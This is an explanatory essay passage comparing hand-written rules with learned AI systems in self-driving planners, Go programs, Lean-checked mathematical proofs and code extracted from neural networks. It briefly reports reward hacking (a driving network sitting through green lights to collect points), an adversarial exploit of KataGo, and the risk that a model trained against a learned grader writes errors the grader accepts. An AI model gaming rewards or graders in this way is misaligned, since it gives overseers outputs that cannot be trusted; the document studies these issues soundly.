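Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the gap it wants to keep. People choose a and δ by hand. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, a target of 15 m/s and a desired gap of 10 metres, a car doing 10 m/s with a 20-metre gap speeds up at about 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, the car brakes gently.

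This rule scored 77 in traffic that reacts to the car, while the best learned planner tested scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which applies the rule with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting plans for four seconds and picks the best. If that plan still leads to a crash within two seconds, it brakes. PDM-Closed scored 92. A version with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan competition, but the learned part adjusted only the section of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the car's steering and speed depended on the first two seconds.

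The learned planners did badly largely because their developers had trained them to predict what a human driver would do next. One scored 86 for prediction but only about 50 for driving, whereas PDM-Closed scored 42 for prediction. A small error puts such a planner in a position the human driver was never in, so it has few training examples to go on. Its next error is then likely to be larger, and in one case the car left the road.

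The contest favoured rule-based planners. PDM-Closed chose its plans with a formula close to the benchmark's own scoring. The other cars also followed the same kind of car-following rule as PDM-Closed, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, acknowledges that this may be an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those cars with ones that had learned from human traffic. On hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The actual human drive, replayed in the same scenarios, rose from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests that the old traffic was unrealistic. However, the new traffic may favour learned planners, since it comes from the same type of neural network as the learned planner that did best in it. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5.

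Learned planners have also improved through trial and error. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a network this way in the simulator instead of by imitation. Their general version scored 90.6 in reactive traffic, slightly below PDM-Closed's 92.1. It reached 93.1 after they matched the training reward to nuPlan's scoring and doubled the training to a billion samples. In another simulator, CARLA, a rule-based planner still scored higher than the learned one, 73 to 64, but it received information about each scenario that no real car would have.

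Since then, the top-scoring planner has changed several times. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a new rule-based planner that clearly beat PDM-Closed. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) has PDM-Closed and a neural-network planner each propose a plan, then uses written rules to choose between them. It scored 94.2. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained by self-play, with no human examples, beat an earlier learned system's score of 93.8, but its comparison doesn't include Mosaic. The best rule-based, learned and hybrid planners now have similar scores on this benchmark, so it no longer gives much reason to prefer one kind.

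nuPlan also spares the planner the hardest part of driving, which is working out what is on the road. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested 16 textbook planners on the imperfect output of UniAD, a learned driving model, in a simulator with realistic camera images. He kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner. Nine of the 16 did better than the original and seven did worse. The best scored 41.8 against 32.0, although one fully learned model scored 44.9. Look had not tuned the planners for this simulator, and the two best had gains of more than six standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They did best with parked and oncoming cars. Against cars that steered straight at them they gained nothing.

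### What the car companies say

Companies developing self-driving cars have moved towards *end-to-end* systems, in which one training process adjusts every step between the camera images and the car's path. Tesla said that version 12 of its driving software, which reached most users in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network. In October 2025 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, defended this design, arguing that a fixed boundary between perception and planning loses information. He said the same network could also produce readable outputs, such as a 3D map of the surroundings.

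Waymo has kept more structure. In December 2025 it said that it trains its system end to end but also has it produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and that a separate layer in the car checks each planned path. Mobileye relies on written rules most openly. In 2017 its researchers published a set of safety rules that includes a minimum following distance:

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B).

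The rear car travels at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes as hard as B. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. A rear car that keeps this distance and reacts as assumed can't hit the front car, regardless of what its neural networks output. Mobileye still presents these rules as a separate check on its learned planners. The check depends on accurate measurements of speed and distance, and none of the three companies publishes enough for outsiders to judge how often such checks intervene.

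### Where the human work goes

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learned systems still rely on human design, but in different places. Like Marcus, he gives the example of image networks built to share weights across a picture. People also choose each network's layout and label its training data, which Brooks considers just as much a way of building in knowledge. He points to a network that misread a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to separate an object's colour from the lighting. Brooks wants comparisons to count everything a solution requires, including electricity and human ingenuity.

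Some of this is now out of date. In 2020 Google researchers removed most of the built-in structure from an image network and matched the best existing networks, but they needed about 300 million training images. Sutton had predicted this trade of built-in structure for data, and AlphaFold 3 reflects a similar one.

Brooks's main point holds up better, and training by reward illustrates it. An earlier driving system gave its network points for travelling at the ideal speed, which at a red light is zero. Early in training, the network sometimes learned to sit through green lights and collect easy points at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based mainly on how much of the route the car completes, and ended the run after a crash. Anyone can read either reward in a few minutes, but the designers of the first one didn't foresee from it that the network would sit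 through green lights. Human design of this kind is a poor substitute for readable rules, because it shapes what a system learns but people can't read the result in it.

### Changing how a car brakes

All these contests measure performance, not how easily an engineer can change a system. PDM-Closed and the tuned version of CaRL finished about one point apart. An engineer who wants the car to brake earlier can change a line in PDM-Closed, but would have to retrain CaRL's two million weights or put written rules around it.

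Le Large and colleagues did the latter in Mosaic. Both of their planners came with an emergency-braking rule that worked only below 5 m/s. The researchers replaced it with a shared check at all speeds and nearly doubled the braking force, so a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in about 6 metres instead of 12. In 1,118 scenarios, crashes that were the car's fault fell from 25 for each planner alone to 16, with no retraining. The program can also report which plan it rejected and why. Look's experiment similarly helped to trace failures. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so those crashes were the fault of UniAD's planner.

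Mosaic's check still failed to prevent 16 crashes. It assumes that other road users keep their speed and direction for the next two seconds, so it can't rule out a collision with a car that swerves.

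## What do the designed parts do in hybrids from AlphaGo to AlphaProof?

The written rules of Go and formal mathematics, unlike those of traffic, cover every case. That makes them about the easiest subjects for a hybrid, and Google DeepMind (called DeepMind until 2023) built its best-known hybrids for them. Each combines a neural network with parts that people wrote, but the written parts contribute to control in different ways.

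### One step of AlphaGo's search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory. A program can't search the whole game, which has about 10^170 positions according to Scientific American, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used two neural networks to get around these problems. Its *policy network* gives each possible move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and in new positions its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. Its *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position, and learned from games the program played against itself.

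People wrote the rules of Go, some of the facts about the board that the networks take as input, and the search that connects the two networks, which is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To choose which move to explore next, it gives each move a the score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average estimate so far of the chance of winning after move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move. n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant that people choose. The second term is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

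Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 25 tries from the current position, so √N is 5:

| Move | P | Tries | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.685 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.450 |

A has the better average, but the search picks B because it has tried B only five times. It follows B's branch to the end and adds a new position there. Suppose the value network rates this position at 0.40. AlphaGo also plays a quick game from there with a much simpler policy. If it loses that game, the result counts as 0, and the program averages the two numbers to get 0.20. B's average then falls to (5 × 0.50 + 0.20)/6 = 0.45, and its score to about 0.67. A's score is now about 0.69, so the search tries A next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most.

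The written rules guarantee that AlphaGo never plays an illegal move. The tree also helps engineers find out why the program lost, but only partly. In the one game Lee won, he played an unexpected 78th move in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that AlphaGo had given this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With P that low, the second term almost disappears, so the search would hardly have explored the move. Hassabis also said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was still about 70% on move 79 and collapsed only around move 87. The engineers could therefore locate the mistake within a few moves, but they couldn't learn why the value network had misjudged the position, because the tree contains only the networks' outputs.

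A readable tree can also be wrong in every branch. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human and combines a network and a search in much the same way. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimates showed a comfortable win until shortly before the capture, because the same network had evaluated every branch.

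### Removing the written parts

DeepMind then removed most of the human input from AlphaGo in stages:

| System | What people still supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, search, facts about the board, human games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, search, the symmetry of the board | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Rules, search | Won 61% of Go games against AlphaGo Zero, and 91% of shogi games against the champion program Elmo |
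| MuZero (2019) | Search, the legal moves in the current position | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned from its own search. In the example above, the policy network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 2%, but the search used 73%, 23% and 4% of its 26 tries on them. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's percentages, and its estimate of the chance of winning towards the result of the game. The next search starts from better probabilities.

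MuZero also learned its own substitute for the rules. One network turns the board into a list of numbers, and another predicts how that list changes after each move. The search works entirely on these lists. This change reduced playing strength by almost nothing, but it made the search somewhat harder to read. A Go player can replay any branch of AlphaZero's tree on a real board, but a branch of MuZero's tree is a series of lists that training never required to correspond to a board, and it may include illegal moves. MuZero still can't play illegal moves in the actual game, because the program filters them out.

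DeepMind kept the search throughout. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with its search, while its network alone was rated 3,055. On this chess-style scale, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. As in Stockfish, the hand-written part that survived is a procedure rather than knowledge about the game. The search makes the program much stronger, but the rules guarantee legal play.

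### New points from a network, deductions from rules

In AlphaGeometry (2024), the designed part does the reasoning. It is a *symbolic engine*, which applies rules of geometry that people wrote until it finds nothing new. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. The engine can then show that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

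The language model learned from problems that the engine produced. DeepMind's researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points its proof needed. Some of these points didn't appear in the statement, and the model learned from them which points to add.

Every deduction comes from the engine, so as long as its written rules are right, a bad suggestion from the language model can waste time but can't lead to a false proof. The engine also makes an accepted proof easy to follow, and an engineer can add a rule without retraining the language model. This is more control than AlphaGo's search gives, although nobody can predict which points the model will suggest.

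The engine also accounts for much of the performance. Of 30 Olympiad problems, it solved 14 by itself, 18 with hand-written tips for adding points and 25 with the language model. Other researchers later combined similar deduction with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 without a neural network. Brandon Colelough, who criticized GPT-3's attempts at Cyc's language, told Scientific American that AlphaGeometry coordinates its two parts well, but in a limited context. Its rules cover only certain kinds of plane geometry.

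### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

AlphaProof covers more of mathematics because it works in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A small piece of Lean's code, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each proof. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

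Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* describes AlphaProof as AlphaZero applied to Lean. What remains to be proved replaces the board position, and a proof step replaces the move. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program starts with a = m + m and b = n + n, and must find a number k such that a + b = k + k. If the network proposes k = m × n, the remaining equation is false for most numbers, so it can't be proved. If it proposes k = m + n, a line of algebra completes the proof and Lean's kernel accepts it.

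Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof spent weeks trying to prove or disprove the translated statements. Each proof that Lean accepted became a training example. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because most were still precise statements that AlphaProof could practise on. During the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof continued training on self-generated variations of the contest problems until it found full solutions to the originals.

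AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

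Lean guarantees that an accepted proof proves the formal statement, but it helps little with the other three abilities. No one could have predicted from Lean's code that AlphaProof would solve the hardest problem and fail both combinatorics problems. The log of a failed search shows which steps didn't lead to a proof, but not why the network never proposed the right one.

### Gold medals without a checker

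A year later, language models did better without Lean. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems. It worked within the contestants' time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model with very little Olympiad-specific work. Former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded the proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same score, also in ordinary language, and the Olympiad's own graders confirmed the score.

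Formal systems also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each solved five of the six 2025 problems in Lean, although Seed-Prover needed extra time after the contest for one of them. The two approaches were therefore about equally good at finding Olympiad proofs, which counts against the claim that AlphaProof showed that designed parts are necessary. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not published how it trained its model, and a model that uses no checker during a test may still have learned from one. Gary Marcus called OpenAI's result impressive and asked how the model differed from its predecessors and what each problem had cost, but The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* says OpenAI did not disclose such details.

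Lean's clearer advantage is that nobody has to grade the proofs. A month before the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that developers could train models on long proofs, because they couldn't hire enough people to grade them. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a system that uses a trained network as the grader instead, and claims scores above the human gold threshold on the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 US Olympiad. But a model trained this way may learn to write mistakes that the grader accepts, whereas Lean would accept a mistaken proof only if its checker had a bug.

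### Checking 722 manuscripts

Marking became a much larger problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts concern 372 of these, or roughly one in eleven.

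OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

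Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a mechanically checked proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge when to expect it to succeed, which they can't do from its successes alone.

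The model could write most of these manuscripts without Lean, but Lean lets readers rely on the results it has checked without having to trust the model. AlphaProof also used the checker to find proofs and learn from them, whereas here it is mainly used to sort the output.

### A correct theorem and an unreliable paper

A Lean proof makes the theorem reliable, but not the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with a claim from school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the proof even though the written version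 was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof together. In one place, the paper limits the size of certain derivatives using four extra derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

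The paper then has the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation, because the program may have proved the result in a different way. This matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the ideas, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

An even more extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said he had not mastered all of the argument himself. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

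Trusting a proof that nobody has read takes several checks. A file could define "even" to mean "any whole number" and then prove that 7 is even, so the communities first needed a trustworthy statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib contained one that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. A file could also assume the conclusion as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, one of them in only about 28 minutes.

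The checkers also had to protect their computers from the code, since a Lean source file can run commands on the computer that compiles it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on an inert export containing only the proof. With these precautions, people can accept a proof from a generator they have no reason to trust, even a hostile one. They still have to understand the statement, but Mathlib's statement is tiny compared with 17 million lines.

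Belle and Marcus recommend hybrids particularly for uses that require explainability and trustworthiness. Alpöge's proof is trustworthy but not very explainable. Anyone can inspect a single line of it, but it is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say what new ideas it contains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that they will spend months looking for those ideas.

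### How many other fields have a complete definition of correctness?

Lean can play this role because mathematics has a complete definition of a correct proof. Correctness depends only on whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended question. After OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

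Similar checks exist for many puzzles and planning problems outside mathematics. For example, a program can confirm that a timetable never puts two classes in the same room at the same time, however the timetable was produced. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve apply the same idea to programs whose results another program can score. Checkers like Lean's can also verify proofs about software, but people have to define what the software should do. Go allows only part of the checking that mathematics does, because its rules determine who won but give no quick way to confirm that a move was the best one.

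Most decisions about people have no such definition. A bank can check that a loan program never approves a minor, but it can't check on the day of the application whether a loan is good, because that depends on whether the borrower repays and on disputed views about fairness. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* makes a similar point about medicine and materials science, where no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain. A written check can still guarantee a particular limit in these fields. For example, a program can check the handedness of AlphaFold 3's molecules, but a molecule that passes may still have the wrong shape.

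Lean also checks only what an AI system submits, not what the system does while working. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 agents at a time worked on that problem for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the Lean verification took another 17 hours. The verification could establish that the theorem was true, but it did not limit what the agents did while they worked on the problem.

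## Can a trained network be turned into readable code?

Lean can verify a proof from an unreadable network because the proof is separate from the network. When a network recognises a tumour or steers a car, there is no such separate object to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore proposes using neural networks to discover methods and then running those methods as ordinary software.

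Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, not because they are inscrutable. Gradient descent works by using the slope of the error to adjust each weight, and programs have no such slopes. With 50 possible symbols, there are about 10^34 programs of 20 symbols, and changing one symbol in a nearly correct program often gives one that doesn't run at all. But once training has found a good method, the slopes are no longer needed. They conclude that replacing a network with code that does the same job shouldn't reduce performance.

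A programmer could type the loan network's 701 numbers into a Python program that does the same arithmetic and makes the same decisions, but the program would be no easier to read than the network. Turning a network into code matters only if the code is simple enough for people to follow, or for a machine to prove things about.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get readable code from a trained network. The network could write down what it has learned, much as physicists turned their sense of how things fall into a law of gravity. Or another AI system could work out the algorithm from the network's weights and activations. Research on recovering algorithms this way is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

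### From a network to an adder

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a team that included Tegmark, automated the second route for very small networks. Their program, MIPS, produces Python code for tasks such as adding two binary numbers. People do this column by column from the right. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry from the previous one, the rules are

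output digit = (a + b + c) mod 2,

next carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, otherwise 0.

When 3 (11 in binary) is added to 1 (01), the first column gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the output digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The second column gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the output digit is again 0 and the carry is 1. The third column contains only the carry, so the answer is 100, or 4.

MIPS starts without these rules. It first trains a *recurrent neural network*, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, between steps. MIPS searches networks of different sizes for the smallest one that gets every test answer right.

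MIPS then simplifies the network. Many sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, because a network can store its hidden numbers in mixed or rescaled form and undo this when it uses them. MIPS looks for a version in which the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. When the task was to add up the last five numbers in a list, the program MIPS produced without simplification started with values such as 198 and 483 and mixed five variables together at every step. With simplification, the five variables held the last five numbers, and the program added them.

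The third step turns the hidden states into whole numbers. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. The two bits are the carry and the output digit. The hidden state has to include the output digit because the network calculates its output from the hidden state alone. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In other tasks, the hidden states fall on evenly spaced points. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

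The network is now a *finite state machine*, so a table can list the next state for every combination of current state and input. The adder has four states and four possible pairs of digits, so its table has 16 rows. MIPS then uses a form of *symbolic regression* to look for short formulas that reproduce the table, which means it searches for a formula that fits the data instead of adjusting the weights of a fixed one. For whole numbers, MIPS fits a straight-line formula if it can, and otherwise tries every formula of up to six symbols. It then puts the formulas into a Python loop. For binary addition, the printed program contains the two rules above, and Michaud and colleagues proved that the program works for numbers it was never tested on.

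### How far did MIPS get?

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer a rule from examples and write the code, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so between them they solved 43.

The comparison wasn't equal. GPT-4 saw ten inputs with their matching outputs and had three attempts, while each network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 million in all. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The GPT-4 model dates from January 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could find programs that a language model missed, and it found some. They didn't claim that MIPS was the better programmer, since language models could already write much more complicated code.

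The failures are probably more informative about larger networks. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. In some tasks, the hidden states were slightly noisy, which put a few wrong entries in the table. A person could have guessed the intended formula despite the errors, but MIPS needed one that fit the whole table. Other networks, such as those that found the most common number in a list, stored information as continuous quantities, so they weren't finite state machines.

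The computation needed for some of the steps also grows very quickly. There are 24 ways to label the states for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The largest network in the benchmark had a hidden state of only 81 numbers.

### Programs from transformers

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended the approach to a transformer that they designed for the purpose. Each of its attention heads copies one earlier value, and each of its small calculating units reads only two numbers. Symbolic regression therefore never has to find a formula with more than two inputs. For one task, the extracted code contained untidy constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but algebra reduced it to

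y = x + w − 2xw,

where x and w are the last two bits. The result is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, which was the rule the network had to learn.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't represent. But a calculation that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, so the design could be hard to scale.

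Ordinary transformers are harder to turn into readable code because they were not designed for it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the whole network into a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a simpler calculation can replace the part of the network that rescales its internal values. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed everything that had little effect on the output, which left three lines that count how often each character appears and choose the one with the highest count.

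Another of their programs makes an interesting comparison with the bracket circuit that OpenAI's researchers found, which averaged the number of open brackets and failed on long lists. The task was to say which symbols could come next in a text with at most four brackets open at once. The extracted program also uses averages, but it allows another opening bracket only if

(share of opening brackets) − (share of closing brackets) < 4 × (share of start markers).

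Every text has exactly one start marker, so the right-hand side shrinks as the text gets longer. For a given number of open brackets, the left-hand side shrinks at the same rate. With three brackets open among 10 symbols, the program compares 0.3 with 0.4. Among 100 symbols, it compares 0.03 with 0.04 and still gives the right answer. A reader can see from the formula why this network works on long inputs.

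Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network, at every position that mattered, on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a network had learned to handle inputs longer than those in its training, and on 9 of 14 simple artificial languages. They failed in all six cases where no network had learned to handle longer inputs. Their networks had at most four layers and 256 numbers per position, or about 3 million weights, while Llama 3.1 has about 130,000 times as many.

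Rudin considered a 90% match too low for an explanation. The mismatch matters less if the program replaces the network, because then nobody relies on the program to describe the network. But users still need to know whether the program is correct, and readability alone doesn't show that.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers restricted so that each part translates directly into Python. One program had to count how often each value appeared in a list. It got every answer right on a sampled test set, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it output six. The code counted to seven correctly, but seven wasn't on its list of possible answers because no training example had required it. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times, and all five versions were correct on all 335,922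 possible inputs. Readable code helped them find the cause of the failure, though they still fixed it by retraining.

A second program was harder to understand. It had to list values in order of frequency. Its code counted them correctly but then multiplied the counts by learned weights to choose each answer. In one case, a correct count of 4s lowered the score of the right answer, 3, by 8.6 and the score of the wrong answer, 4, by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could trace that mistake, but they couldn't recover the program's whole method. Extraction can also lose accuracy, because these networks blend several choices during training and the code must pick one. At one stage of training, a network for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%.

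### Copying what a network does

Another approach ignores the weights and imitates the network's behaviour. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network that has learned to act by trial and error. One of the paper's tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart. In each round, according to *MAVIPER* (2022), the current tree controls the cart, and the network then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reached. VIPER adds these answers to its data and fits a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

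Letting the tree choose the actions during training avoids the problem that the learned planners had on nuPlan, where small errors led to positions missing from the training data. VIPER also uses the network's estimates of how much each mistake would hurt performance. When the pole is nearly upright, a push in either direction may be fine, so the tree can use its questions for situations where the choice matters.

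The trees got perfect scores in Bastani and colleagues' tests, which included the video game Pong. But a tree can succeed by making different moves from the network, so *MoËT* (2019), which develops a related method, measures a tree's score and its agreement with the network separately. The trees were also larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

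VIPER is limited mainly by what a decision tree can express. The network's size matters less because VIPER needs only the network's answers and estimates of future reward. Each question in the tree tests one input, such as the angle of the pole, so each input must be meaningful by itself. A tree also cannot contain loops.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much loops can matter. Its system, LEAPS, first learns from 50,000 random programs to represent each program as a point, so that programs that behave similarly are close together. Given a new task, it searches among these points for a program that earns a high reward, rather than extracting one from a network that can already do the task. In the tasks, a simulated robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers.

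LEAPS solved a staircase task perfectly with a loop that repeats a few moves, while VIPER's decision tree scored 0.02 out of 1. The tree's low score is partly due to the network it copies, since it can hardly do better than that network. When Trivedi and colleagues enlarged the staircase and a maze to 100 by 100 squares, the LEAPS programs still scored 1.00 on both, while the networks scored 0.04 or less.

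LEAPS did worse on tasks that needed longer programs. It scored 0.45 on a task where the robot had to collect a marker from every square, compared with 0.90 for a network. It scored 0.18 on cleaning a house, although the networks scored almost nothing there. But people could improve its programs by hand. Volunteers who read its programs for three tasks it hadn't fully solved raised the average score by 97% with three edits.

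### What if there is no short program?

People could have written a short program for most of these tasks. That made the tasks good tests, because researchers could recognise a correct answer. It also means that the successes provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody has a short program.

Face recognition is one of these. Suppose someone extracts the following program from a network that checks whether two photographs show the same person:

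1. Turn each photograph into a list of 500 numbers.
2. Measure the distance between the two lists.
3. If the distance is below 0.6, answer yes.

The second and third lines are readable, but the first contains nearly the whole network. It might be possible to break that line down into edges, shadows and the shapes of noses, but the description may never become short. People recognise faces easily but can't write down how they do it.

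Translation is difficult for a different reason. Many judgements, such as whether a sentence sounds polite or sarcastic, depend on a little evidence from many words at once. A program that makes these judgements may need large tables of weights, like the one in the ranking program that Lee and colleagues couldn't fully explain. The program would also be long, because a good translator has to know many separate facts, such as which word for "bank" goes with a river. If there are 100,000 words and phrases with ten facts about each, any program that translates equally well must contain a million facts in some form. Length alone wouldn't make it unreadable, since anyone can look up an entry in a long dictionary and correct it.

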